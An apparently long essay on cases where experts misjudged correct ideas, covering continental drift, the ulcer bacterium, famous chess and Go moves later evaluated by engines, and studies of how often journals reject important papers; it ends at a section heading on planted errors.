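
### Wegener's moving continents

Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents drift. Mapmakers had long noticed that the edges of some continents fit together, and geologists had found similar fossils and rock formations on continents an ocean apart. The usual explanation was that land had once connected the continents and later collapsed to form the ocean floor as the Earth cooled and shrank.

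By the early twentieth century that explanation was failing. Measurements of gravity showed that continents float on denser material, so they cannot sink and become ocean floor. The discovery of heat from radioactivity also removed the reason for thinking that the Earth was steadily shrinking. Wegener therefore had fossil evidence that the continents had once been connected, and physical evidence that no continent between them could have sunk. He reconciled the two by proposing that the continents had moved sideways. This also explained why some rocks formed in a climate that does not match their present latitude.

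Wegener could not explain what moved the continents. The forces he suggested, from the Earth's rotation and the tides, were far too weak. He also expected the continents to move much faster than the now accepted average of 3 to 10 centimeters a year, which was too slow for anyone in his day to measure.

In *Continental Drift*, Oreskes says the common textbook explanation, that geologists rejected drift because it lacked a mechanism, is false. Geologists knew that Scandinavia had been rising ever since its ice sheet melted, which meant the material underneath could flow. The British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that radioactive heat drives slow currents in this material, which carry the continents along. That is close to the modern explanation. Many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause, but American opposition to drift did not soften.

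Oreskes traces the hostility to Wegener to American geologists' existing beliefs about how to do science. They thought a good scientist should weigh several hypotheses against the evidence, and Wegener seemed to have chosen one and then looked for support. They also used the present as their guide to the past, inferring ancient climates from fossil animals. If Wegener was right, a continent in the tropics need not have had tropical animals, so those inferences would be unreliable.

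Their best objection was more technical. Mountains could float because the rock beneath them is lighter than elsewhere, or because it is thicker. Two American geodesists, John Hayford and William Bowie, had assumed it was lighter and predicted the effects on gravity across the United States very precisely. Drifting continents would squeeze the crust and make it thicker in places, which seemed to contradict their successful theory. But the accurate predictions mainly showed that mountains float, and Americans only came to treat them as proof that differences in density were the reason over time.

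Wegener's critics offered a weaker theory of their own. In 1933 Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis suggested that narrow land bridges, like the isthmus of Panama, had risen between the continents and later sunk. The only evidence for these bridges was the fossils they were meant to explain, but the idea was popular enough to end the American debate over continental drift for two decades.

Popular accounts usually place the decisive moment at a symposium in New York in 1926. NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)* describes speakers who were sarcastic to the point of insult while Wegener sat smoking. Newman (1995), in *American Intransigence*, argues that the meeting did not turn American geologists against continental drift, since they had already discussed it extensively. He also argues that the papers given there were not good enough to justify rejecting every form of the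 theory. Newman puts much of the blame for the rejection on American chauvinism, but Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought*, prefers Oreskes's explanation.

Oreskes concludes that continental drift had both evidence and a cause. Her conclusion relies partly on hindsight. Later work confirmed most of Wegener's evidence and Holmes's currents, but a geologist in 1930 could not have known that it would. Holmes had shown how continents might move, but nobody had yet observed anything that only moving continents could produce.

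Such observations came from magnetism. Some rocks preserve the direction of the Earth's magnetic field when they form. In the 1950s two British groups found that old rocks pointed to magnetic poles away from their present positions, so either the poles or the continents had moved. If only the poles had moved, rocks on every continent should record the same path. By the late 1950s comparisons between India and Australia favored moving continents.

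The sea floor provided a stricter test of continental drift. The American geologist Harry Hess suggested that the ocean crust splits apart at mid-ocean ridges, and his colleague Robert Dietz added that lava fills the gap. Other scientists had shown that the Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time. Lawrence Morley in Canada, and Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, combined the two ideas. New rock records the field as it cools and then moves away from the ridge, so they predicted that the sea floor would carry parallel stripes of normal and reversed magnetism. The theory of sunken land bridges gave no reason to expect such stripes. Surveys of the sea floor, which the US Navy had funded since the war, had confirmed the prediction by 1966. By the early 1970s plate tectonics, which includes drift, was the unifying theory of geology.

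### The bacterium in the stomach

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, saw spiral bacteria in a sample of inflamed stomach lining. Doctors believed that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live in and that excess acid caused ulcers. They had good evidence for the role of acid. Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* notes that acid-reducing treatments healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo. But the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the treatment.

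Marshall, a trainee doctor, joined Warren in 1981, and the next year they examined 100 patients. Their first 34 attempts to grow the bacterium failed because the laboratory threw the cultures away after two days. Over Easter 1982, busy technicians left the 35th culture in the incubator for five days, and colonies appeared. The species is now called *Helicobacter pylori*.

The bacteria turned up in all 13 patients with an ulcer of the duodenum, just below the stomach, and in about four fifths of the 22 with a stomach ulcer. *Helicobacter Connections* (Marshall, 2018) also lists them in 8 of the 16 patients whose stomachs looked normal. Chance could hardly explain the result for duodenal ulcers, but some critics said the bacteria might be harmless and thrive in people who already had ulcers. Marshall has admitted that gastroenterologists were never going to accept a revolution based on "13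 patients from Perth", according to the Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling*.

In 1983 the Australian gastroenterology society rejected Marshall's abstract for its annual meeting, though it accepted 59 of the 67 submissions (Thagard, 1997, *Ulcers and Bacteria I*). Ian Munro, the editor of *The Lancet*, struggled to find reviewers who thought the full paper important (Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory, 2005, *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*). He wrote to Marshall that he believed the journal should publish it, and did so in June 1984, five months after receiving it. An accompanying editorial said that if the bacteria really were the cause, "this work is very important indeed".

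Marshall had failed to infect pigs, so in 1984 he drank a culture of about a billion bacteria. Within days he was vomiting, and a biopsy showed severe inflammation of the stomach. He had gastritis, which cleared up without treatment, and he never developed an ulcer. Popular accounts get this wrong. Kao (2000) writes in *Barry Marshall, MD, and Robin Warren, MD* that he documented his ulcers and their cure, and Weintraub (2010) makes the same mistake in the headline *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*. The experiment showed that the bacteria cause inflammation in a healthy stomach, which answered those who thought them harmless, but it did not establish what causes ulcers.

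Treatment trials settled the question. Marshall, Warren and their colleagues studied 100 infected patients with duodenal ulcers. Each patient received either an acid-reducing drug or bismuth, a metal that kills the bacteria, plus either an antibiotic or a placebo. They reported in 1988 that ulcers came back within a year in 84% of the patients who were still infected and in 21% of those who were not. A group in Houston published similar findings in 1992. Critics said that bismuth might heal ulcers in some other way, and that it darkens the stool, so patients could guess what they were taking. In 1993 an Austrian team answered both objections by leaving out the bismuth. In Thagard's summary, ulcers recurred in 85% of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug and in 2% of those who also took antibiotics.

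In February 1994 a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients infected with the bacterium. That was ten years after the *Lancet* paper, but only six years after the first large controlled trial and about one year after the Austrian trial. Kimball Atwood, who wrote the Science-Based Medicine post, argued in a 2004 essay that acceptance kept pace with the trials, and these dates support his argument.

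Some experts did scorn Marshall. A cancer researcher called his idea a "totally crazy hypothesis", and Walter Peterson, a sceptical gastroenterologist, told Good Morning America that Marshall came across as a zealot. But the cancer researcher set out to disprove the idea and concluded that the bacterium was a major factor in both ulcers and stomach cancer. Doctors also ran trials, which they would not have done if they had closed their minds to the idea. Those who went on prescribing only acid-reducing drugs after 1993 are harder to defend.

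### What a careful judge had to accept

A reader can test these cases by asking whether the evidence presented by a given date would have obliged a careful judge to accept the claim. The evidence that a bacterium causes ulcers was not strong enough in 1984, was debatable after 1988, and was strong enough in 1993. The evidence for continental drift was not strong enough in 1926 but was by 1966, although nothing in 1926 justified calling the theory unscientific.

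Whether it was reasonable to doubt Semmelweis depends on who was judging and which claim they were judging. A reader in Paris who had only the first clinic's figures could still suspect an epidemic. Klein, who ran that clinic, could compare it with the one next door, where an epidemic should have killed as many women. By the end of 1848 he had little excuse for doubting that handwashing worked. Anyone could still reasonably doubt Semmelweis's broader claim that decaying matter caused every case.

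People judging a claim may have a duty to try it out even when they need not accept it. Washing hands in chlorine cost very little, so a hospital did not need proof before starting. The case of John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, is harder. From 1958 he treated ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics, and he eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his paper in 1966, and a medical disciplinary committee later fined him. Neither the journal nor the committee had to believe him on the evidence he showed, because his notes did not record how each patient fared and he never identified a bacterium.

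In 1967 Lykoudis asked the Greek health minister for a trial in a state hospital, with 50 patients on his treatment and 50 on the usual one. He said he could understand why the authorities would not approve his medicine, but not why they would not test it. They refused again. Atwood thinks Lykoudis was treated unfairly, but points out that Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor with an unproven regimen, made much the same appeal, with similar testimonials. No health ministry can test every remedy that patients praise. But Lykoudis's treatment used known drugs against a common, recurring disease, and 100 patients would probably have been enough to show an effect as large as the one later trials found.

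## Game moves that experts misjudged and computers later settled

Experts' mistakes about games are easier to study than their mistakes about ulcers or continental drift. Doctors took about ten years to settle the argument over ulcers, and geologists took more than fifty to accept that continents move. In games, strong players all see the same move and comment on it within minutes, and recordings preserve what they said before anyone knew how the game would end. In chess and Go, the board also shows everything that matters, so nobody has to reconstruct what evidence the experts had. A stronger engine can later evaluate the move, and for some chess endings a tablebase gives the true answer.

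### Two bishops against a knight

In 1851 the chess writers Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which a king and two bishops face a king and a knight. The defender keeps the knight diagonally next to a corner of the board, with the king beside it. Kling and Horwitz judged that the bishops could not break this arrangement. For more than a century, endgame books taught that a defender who reached it would draw.

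In the early 1980s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, computed the whole ending. Five pieces can stand on 64 squares in at most 64⁵ ways, or about 1.07 billion, so a computer can list them all. The program first marks every checkmate and then works backward. It marks a position as a win if at least one move leads to a loss for the opponent, and as a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. It repeats these two steps until there is nothing new to mark, and the remaining positions are draws.

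The two bishops turned out to win from almost every position, including the one that Kling and Horwitz thought safe. The attacker can need as many as 66 moves to capture the knight or give checkmate. This conflicted with the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The International Chess Federation already allowed more moves in a few endings and added this one in the 1980s, but it abolished all the exceptions in 1992. In tournaments, the defender can therefore claim a draw in some positions that the bishops would otherwise win.

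The case shows how a wrong verdict can last for 130 years in a game that thousands of strong players study. An analyst could test the defense only by looking for a way through it, and a plan that needs dozens of exact moves, with little visible progress along the way, seems to be failing for most of that time. Kling and Horwitz did not, however, reject a winning method that someone had shown them.

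### Opening moves in backgammon

Backgammon uses dice, so a good move often loses, and a single game gives almost no evidence of whether a move was good. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro at IBM developed TD-Gammon, a program that learned by playing against itself. After each move, it shifted its estimate of the winning chances in the previous position toward its estimate for the new one. At the end of the game, it shifted the last estimate toward the actual result.

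With an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1, most experts used the 1 to place a single piece on their own five point, one of the most valuable points on the board. If the opponent failed to hit it, they could add a second piece on the next turn and hold the point, but 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls hit it. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to advance one of the two pieces furthest from home, which risks less.

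Players compared the two openings with *rollouts*. A program plays thousands of games from each position, taking both sides and rolling new dice every time, and averages the results. A game is worth one, two or three points, and single results typically differ from the average by a little over a point. Averaging 10,000 games reduces that error to a little over a hundredth of a point, which is enough to distinguish moves that no person could tell apart by experience.

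The rollouts favored TD-Gammon's choice for 4-1 and 5-1, and most tournament players switched. The two plays for 2-1 scored almost the same, and people still use both. If a program plays one type of position badly, its rollouts will underrate every move that leads there. But programs that other developers trained separately gave much the same answers.

### AlphaGo's move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Territory is easiest to secure near the edges, so a stone's distance from the edge matters. Stones on the third line from the edge mainly secure territory, while stones on the fourth mainly build *influence*, which is strength toward the center that may be useful later.

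On March 10, 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, played the second game of a five-game match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Lee had just placed a white stone on the fourth line from the right edge. On move 37, AlphaGo put a black stone diagonally next to it, on the fifth line. Go players call this a *shoulder hit*, and they knew it well as a fourth-line move against a stone on the third line. On the fifth line, it seemed to give away far too much territory, since White could push along the fourth line and take a wide strip at the edge.

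Michael Redmond, an American professional of the highest rank, was commenting live in English. He placed the stone on his demonstration board, then moved it because he assumed someone had transmitted the move wrongly. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* (2016), a blog post from the following day, describes a first impression of "a beginner move" that would let White firm up the whole right side. Lee left his chair and used more than 15 minutes of his time before he answered. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo, told *Wired* that he had never seen a human play such a move, and called it beautiful.

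The doubt lasted a few hours at most. At the press conference that day, after AlphaGo had won the game, Redmond said that it had made some dangerous-looking moves "but managed to make them work", according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016). Commentators changed their minds because AlphaGo kept winning, not because they had found a line of play that showed why the move was good. Its wins were reasonable evidence that it was a strong player, but a strong player can win despite a poor move.

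As Google explained after the match, the much-repeated figure of 1 in 10,000 for move 37 is an estimate of how likely a human was to play it, not of how likely it was to succeed. DeepMind had first trained AlphaGo on games by human experts, so one of its neural networks could predict which moves a person would consider. A second network estimated who would win from a given position. AlphaGo used the first network to choose which moves to examine and then searched ahead. Redmond told the American Go E-Journal the next day that one of the programmers had looked into the files and found that move 37 had been at the very edge of the search, and that AlphaGo raised it to first choice after examining the variations.

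### What later engines make of the move

Stronger programs confirm that move 37 was good, but not that it was extraordinary. KataGo, a free engine that professionals now use for study, would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). A more recent version of its network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. KataGo's estimate of who is ahead barely changes over move 37 and the next few moves. KataGo also rates other moves about as highly, and does not mark Lee's reply as a mistake.

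This contradicts the usual story. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls the move decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Redmond's account from the time fits the engines' analysis better. He thought that Lee had a good chance until the middle of the game, and that Lee then played a few slack moves while AlphaGo built up an advantage almost unnoticed. The stone's usefulness a hundred moves later doesn't prove that AlphaGo foresaw it, because both players chose the moves in between with the stone already on the board.

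The commentators were less reliable about the game as a whole than about this one move. The American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that AlphaGo's estimate showed it winning from about halfway through the game, when the professionals still could not tell who was ahead. Lee said he never felt he was leading.

A better example of a false rejection is a corner move that Go players had dismissed for generations. A player can invade a corner at the 3-3 point, where the third lines from two edges cross, and secure the territory there at once. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) explains that experts had long considered this unsuitable for the opening because the textbook continuation gives the opponent too much influence. AlphaGo invaded early but left out several of the textbook exchanges, so the opponent gained less. By April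 2017 at least one professional had tried the idea in an official game, and early invasions have since become routine. The experts had a fair case against the old sequence, but they wrongly rejected the invasion itself without noticing that they could stop the sequence sooner.

### Lee Sedol's move 78

Three days after move 37, Lee won the fourth game with a move that experts praised at once. AlphaGo had a strong position until move 78, when Lee wedged a white stone between black ones near the center of the board. AlphaGo answered badly and never recovered. Redmond called the move "really brilliant" in Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), a running report on the match. The Chinese champion Gu Li reportedly called it divine. Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it, the same as for move 37.

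The move was probably unsound. In apetresc's *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016), a forum thread from the day of the game, a strong amateur noted that two other professional commentators could not make the wedge work if Black answered correctly. Redmond studied the position overnight, and Garlock's *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (2016) describes him the next day as convinced that the move did not work. A later thread, *Revisiting Lee Sedol’s match 4 “God move”* (2018), gives the refutation found by Kim Myungwan, one of those two commentators. Black should have replied directly below the wedge, but AlphaGo played one point further to the left.

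AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) supports the critics, reporting that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead in AlphaGo's position after move 78. Lee may still have made the best practical choice. He was behind, so a sound, quiet move would probably have lost slowly, whereas the wedge gave AlphaGo a problem it failed to solve. But anyone who praised the move as correct on the day had made a false acceptance, which Lee's win encouraged.

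Professionals could refute move 78 within a day because its value depended on a short fight they could read out move by move. Move 37 led to simple, foreseeable shapes, but the value of those shapes depended on the next 50 or 100 moves. No one could work that out at the board, so checking the move was about as hard as finding it.

### Kasparov and Deep Blue

In May 1997, world chess champion Garry Kasparov recognized a computer's moves as good but misjudged where they came from. In the second game of his match against IBM's Deep Blue, the machine passed up a chance to win pawns at move 36 and instead made quiet moves that left him without counterplay. *Some questions after move 37* (2016) recounts that he recognized the logical choice of a strong human player and could not believe that a computer was capable of it, so he accused IBM of secretly having a person help the machine. IBM later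 published the machine's logs, and no evidence of human help has emerged.

Kasparov resigned that game after White's 45th move. By the next day, analysts had found that he could apparently have forced a draw by checking repeatedly, because Deep Blue had left its king exposed. Kasparov would normally have looked for such a chance. Although he had given Deep Blue too little credit for one good move, he seems to have assumed that a machine that had played so well would not allow a simple draw.

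Something similar may have happened in the first game. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's developers, told the writer Nate Silver that a bug had made the program choose a move at random near the end, when it was already losing. Kasparov reportedly took the strange move as a sign that the machine could see unusually far ahead. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* estimates that he played about 200 rating points below his usual strength in the match, a large drop for a world champion. Some of that drop may be due to the unfamiliar opponent rather than any single move.

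### How far to trust an engine

Strong engines also misjudge some positions. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. It plays poor moves from the start, and by the ninth move KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 90%. The program then sets a trap that a human would easily see and avoid, and KataGo's position collapses. In Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, KataGo's developer describes training KataGo on a single Go problem that all modern engines got wrong, to find out whether it could learn the solution.

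Researchers can measure such errors when they know the perfect answer. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* (Müller, 2024) describes tests of this kind for chess and Go.

A match in 2026 gave a better idea of where engines are stronger than people. Shin Jinseo, by far the best human Go player, played KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, and won two games out of three. In *Go lives*, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse, who thinks Shin Jinseo calculated better than KataGo in all three games but the engine had better judgment. A person may read out two lines of play that leave him ahead by seven or eight points and still be unable to tell which is better. The backgammon expert Kit Woolsey had earlier noticed a similar pattern in TD-Gammon, which he found strongest in vague positions and weaker where a person could work out the answer exactly.

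If Morse is right, an engine's evaluation is most trustworthy for moves like move 37, in quiet positions where its long experience helps, and less trustworthy for tactical moves like move 78. However, professionals had found a concrete refutation of move 78 before any stronger engine analyzed the position, so the verdict on that move does not depend on the engine alone.

Engines also make it harder to say what "the best move" means. KataGo has a handicap mode that favors risky moves a weaker opponent is likely to answer badly, even though they may be worse against perfect play. When KataGo played a very unusual third move in the first game, Shin Jinseo thought it was meant to exploit him, played too defensively, and lost. But according to Morse, KataGo's settings for handicap games had been turned down.

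### Whether people can learn such moves

Professionals soon began to copy AlphaGo, and their play improved by the engines' standard. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they used an engine to compare the estimated chance of winning after the player's move with the chance after the engine's own choice. A smaller difference meant a better move. Players made significantly better moves after engines surpassed humans. They also played more moves that had no precedent in earlier games, and these new moves were good more often than before.

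That study used an engine to grade players who had also trained with engines, so someone who had memorized an engine's openings would score well without understanding them. Results against other people can't settle how much the players understood, since their opponents studied with the same programs. Shin Jinseo's match against KataGo is a useful check because he had to win games, not just agree with an engine. In the second game, KataGo steered into one of the most complicated known corner sequences, in which professionals still trick one another. Shin had memorized the answers from KataGo itself and played them perfectly. But he could not have played the rest of the game from memory, and he won a difficult fight later on.

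Morse also writes that players first expected to copy the engines' new patterns, but eventually learned that they could break off any pattern early if another part of the board mattered more, as AlphaGo had done in the corner. A player who understands this can use it in positions that no engine has shown them.

Lisa Schut and colleagues tested more directly whether experts can learn a program's ideas in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They studied AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess from the rules alone, and searched its neural network for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines it chose from inferior ones. They kept a pattern only if examples of it could teach another network to choose better moves and the pattern seemed new compared with human games.

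Four top grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that called for these ideas. Next they studied AlphaZero's lines in the same positions, and finally they tried new ones. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often at the end than at the start. They had evidently learned something from the examples alone, since nobody could tell them what the idea was. But the study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle.

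## How often reviewers reject work that later proves important

Nobody has graded every verdict that referees give, so most of what people believe about referees comes from their famous mistakes. But researchers have used journal records and databases of ordinary papers to study how often journals reject good work.

### Rejected papers that later won Nobel Prizes

*Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries* (Campanario, 2009) examines the autobiographies, lectures and interviews of Nobel laureates in the sciences. It reports 24 laureates who had trouble getting referees or editors to accept their work, and 19 whose discoveries met with scepticism from other scientists.

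Some of the referees judged correct results to be wrong. When three physicists reported what turned out to be superfluidity in helium-3, a referee argued that the system "cannot do what the authors are suggesting it does". But many of the rejections had nothing to do with correctness. In 1937 the editors of *Nature* told Hans Krebs that they already had enough letters to fill seven or eight weeks, and offered to hold his report on the citric acid cycle until they had room. He sent it to another journal, which published it within two months. A referee found the first paper on the scanning tunneling microscope "not interesting enough". At least one rejection was right, because the referee found mistakes in Robert Laughlin's first theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect.

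Gans and Shepherd (1994), in *How Are the Mighty Fallen*, asked leading economists about their rejections and received more than 60 essays, 15 of them from Nobel laureates. Most respondents had had papers rejected, often many times. Three journals rejected George Akerlof's "Market for Lemons" before a fourth published it in 1970 (Klein 2010, *Before They Were Famous*).

Both collections list famous cases and leave out equally important papers that had no trouble, so they cannot be used to estimate how often reviewers reject important work. Campanario warns that his results do not generalize to all laureates.

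Rejection is also too common to be good evidence that reviewers misjudged a paper. *Science* accepts less than 6% of submissions, *Nature* 8% to 12% and *PNAS* 14.7%, according to *Gender differences in submission behavior exacerbate publication disparities in elite journals* (2026), and editors reject many of the rest without review. Scientists who submit to such journals will have papers rejected even if no referee ever mistakes a correct result for a wrong one.

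In *Rejecting highly cited papers*, Campanario and Acedo (2007) surveyed 815 scientists who had written highly cited papers, and 132 replied. Of these, 85 (64%) reported some difficulty with referees, editors or other scientists. But people with a grievance may be more likely to reply. The share among all 815 would be 10% if none of those who didn't reply had any difficulty, and 94% if all of them did.

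### What became of rejected manuscripts

A journal's files include papers that never became well-known examples. In *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals in 2003 and 2004. The journals accepted 62, and 757 of the others eventually appeared elsewhere, according to Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014). Siler and colleagues then counted the citations each paper received from later papers.

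On average, accepted papers received more citations than rejected ones, and papers that editors rejected after review received more than those they rejected without review. Papers that referees had scored higher also tended to receive more citations. But the journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

Someone who picked 62 of the 819 published papers at random would expect to include only one of the top 14, and would miss them all about one time in three. The editors' result therefore gives no sign that they could spot the most cited papers, but it doesn't show that they were biased against them either. The comparison of averages is also weaker evidence of good judgment than it looks, because a paper in a famous journal gets some of its citations from the journal's fame.

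In *Peer review and gatekeeping*, Bloom (2014), then executive editor of the *BMJ*, one of the three journals, separates two decisions that authors often confuse. Specialists judge whether a study is sound, while editors judge whether it will interest their readers. *BMJ* editors look for research that could affect clinical practice, whether or not other researchers will cite it. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* (2026) describes a typical desk rejection as one editor's quick decision, often based on the title, the abstract and a brief look at the paper. Such an editor has hardly checked whether the result is right, so most of the 12 desk rejections were probably not false rejections.

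*The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* (2011) uses citations to measure how often a journal wrongly accepted or rejected papers. The journal accepted 128 papers, 55 of which received fewer citations than expected. Of the 379 it rejected, 92 (24%) later received more citations than average. The study counts the other 287 rejections as correct, including those of papers that were never published, some of which may have been sound.

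The largest of these studies suggests fewer mistakes. In *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, Paine and Fox (2018) collected usable answers from ecology authors about the history of 10,580 published papers. Of the papers that were rejected and then published in a lower-ranked journal, only 3.8% were cited more than the median paper in the journal that had rejected them.

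That is the closest any of these records comes to a rate, but it probably undercounts even the papers that would have been well cited. A rejected paper has to beat the median without the more famous journal's name to help it. The survey also left out everyone whose paper never reached an indexed journal. For the five journals that supplied their true rejection rates, the authors' answers implied rates only 58% to 71% as high.

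Paine and Fox also report that 9.2% of rejected manuscripts became "high-impact" papers, meaning that they ranked in the top tenth for citations in the journal that eventually published them. About 10% of all papers meet that definition, so the rejected papers met it about as often as any others. Paine and Fox call 9.2% a low error rate, but it is little evidence either way about whether the first journal made a mistake.

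### Whether novelty counts against a paper

Siler and colleagues suspected that journals have trouble with unconventional work. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues tested this in *Is novel research worth doing?* (2022), using about 27,000 submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. They measured a paper's novelty by how rarely other scientists cite the same pairs of journals that appear in its reference list.

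The journals accepted the most novel fifth of papers 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, compared with an average acceptance rate of 32%. Editors were more responsible for this than referees, whose recommendations hardly depended on novelty. At *Cell*, a leading biology journal, editors accepted the most novel papers 18.1 points more often than the least novel even when the referees were equally enthusiastic. Papers did best overall if they combined a few unusual pairings with mostly conventional ones.

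This is good evidence against the idea that referees reject whatever is new, but it doesn't show whether they reject work that contradicts their views. A paper arguing that bacteria cause ulcers could cite much the same journals as one arguing that acid does, and so score no higher for novelty. Teplitskiy and colleagues also left out about half of the papers that *Cell* rejected, because they could not match them to a published version. Novelty may also delay papers that journals don't reject. Information Matters' *Higher novelty longer handling process* (2022), an essay on a study of about 700,000 publications, reports that journals took longer to handle more novel papers.

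Studies of research funding have more often found a bias against novelty. Teplitskiy and colleagues favor Gross and Bergstrom's explanation, which is that reviewers should be skeptical of a surprising idea, and a grant applicant, unlike someone submitting a paper, has no results yet to persuade them. One of Campanario's cases fits this well. In 1980 Mario Capecchi applied to the US National Institutes of Health for money to test whether he could alter a chosen gene in mammalian cells. The reviewers thought the new DNA had almost no chance of finding its matching sequence, and refused. Four years later he applied again with good evidence that it worked, and their reply began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel Prize in 2007.

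### Papers that found their readers decades later

A paper can also pass review and then go almost unread for decades. Citation researchers call it a *sleeping beauty* if it later becomes popular. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) searched 22 million papers for examples in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*.

They scored each paper by comparing its yearly citations with a straight line on a graph, drawn from its count in the year of publication to its count in the year with the most citations. For each year in between, they took the paper's shortfall from the line and divided it by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. The score is the sum of the results. A paper with no citations until its fiftieth year, when it receives 100, falls short by 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 98, for a score of 2,450.

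That would put it slightly ahead of the 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, which ranks fourteenth with a score of 2,258 and whose citations rose sharply in 1994. A 1906 paper by Herbert Freundlich on how dissolved substances stick to surfaces ranks first, and its citations rose sharply in 2002. Ke and colleagues found that scores vary continuously, with no sharp line between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers.

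Luck could explain some of the milder cases of delayed recognition. *A mathematical theory of citing* shows that simulated scientists who choose their references at random will sometimes ignore a paper for ten years and then cite it widely. Luck is unlikely to explain the extreme cases. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, no paper scored above 30 on their measure of delayed recognition, while one real paper scored 1,722.

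The study measures neglect much more than false rejection. Journals had published all of these papers, and low citation counts don't show that anyone thought them wrong. For about 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. Specialists in the original field may have judged the work correctly, and scientists in other fields later found a use for it. The study also left out nearly 13 million papers with no citations, so it could not detect important results that nobody had cited yet.

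### After an eminent scientist dies

Max Planck, a founder of quantum physics, remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, note that earlier studies found little support for the claim that established scientists are slower than newcomers to accept revolutionary ideas. They tested the related claim that, in ordinary research, an eminent scientist's presence keeps other people's ideas out of a field.

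"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examined 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It used the content of recent papers to define the small subfields in which each scientist had worked, 3,076 in all, and compared them with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, and everyone else published 8.6% more. The additional papers came mainly from people who had worked in other fields. These papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

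Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the star scientists had used their influence over journals or funding to block outsiders. The outsiders mostly seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a leading figure, whereas Planck's remark suggests that they had been submitting papers all along and having them rejected. There were exceptions, and fewer outsiders arrived where the star's close collaborators had influence over funding or publication. Chandrasekhar similarly dropped the problem of collapsing stars after his dispute with Eddington, and journals would have no record of the papers he might have written on it.

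### What a true rate would require

Nearly all of these studies use citations to decide which papers deserved acceptance. Citations are a fair measure of a paper's attention but a poor guide to its correctness. Papers refuting Kapranov and Voevodsky's false theorem add to its citations, while Wantzel's correct theorem went almost uncited. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan argue, in work summarized in NBER's *Bias against Novelty in Science* (2016), that counting citations for only a few years can miss the value of novel research.

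To measure false rejection itself, researchers with a journal's complete files would still have to read the referees' reports and separate objections to correctness from complaints that a paper was dull or unsuitable. They would then have to take a random sample of the papers and find out which were correct, by repeating the experiments or checking the proofs more strictly than the referees had. This last step would take the most work, and none of the studies described here attempted it.

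Anyone measuring how often referees are mistaken would have to choose between the share of correct papers that they reject and the share of rejected papers that are correct, which are easy to confuse. Suppose that referees reject 10% of correct papers and 70% of wrong ones. If 800 of 1,000 submissions are correct, they reject 80 correct papers and 140 wrong ones, so more than a third of their rejections are mistakes. If only 50 are correct, as might happen with claimed proofs of a famous conjecture, they reject 5 correct papers and 665 wrong ones, so fewer than 1% of their rejections are mistakes. The referees are equally skilled in both cases, and only the share of correct submissions has changed. Experimenters who plant errors in papers can set that share themselves and know in advance which verdicts are right.

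## Experiments on how well experts judge proofs and papers

### Papers with planted errors

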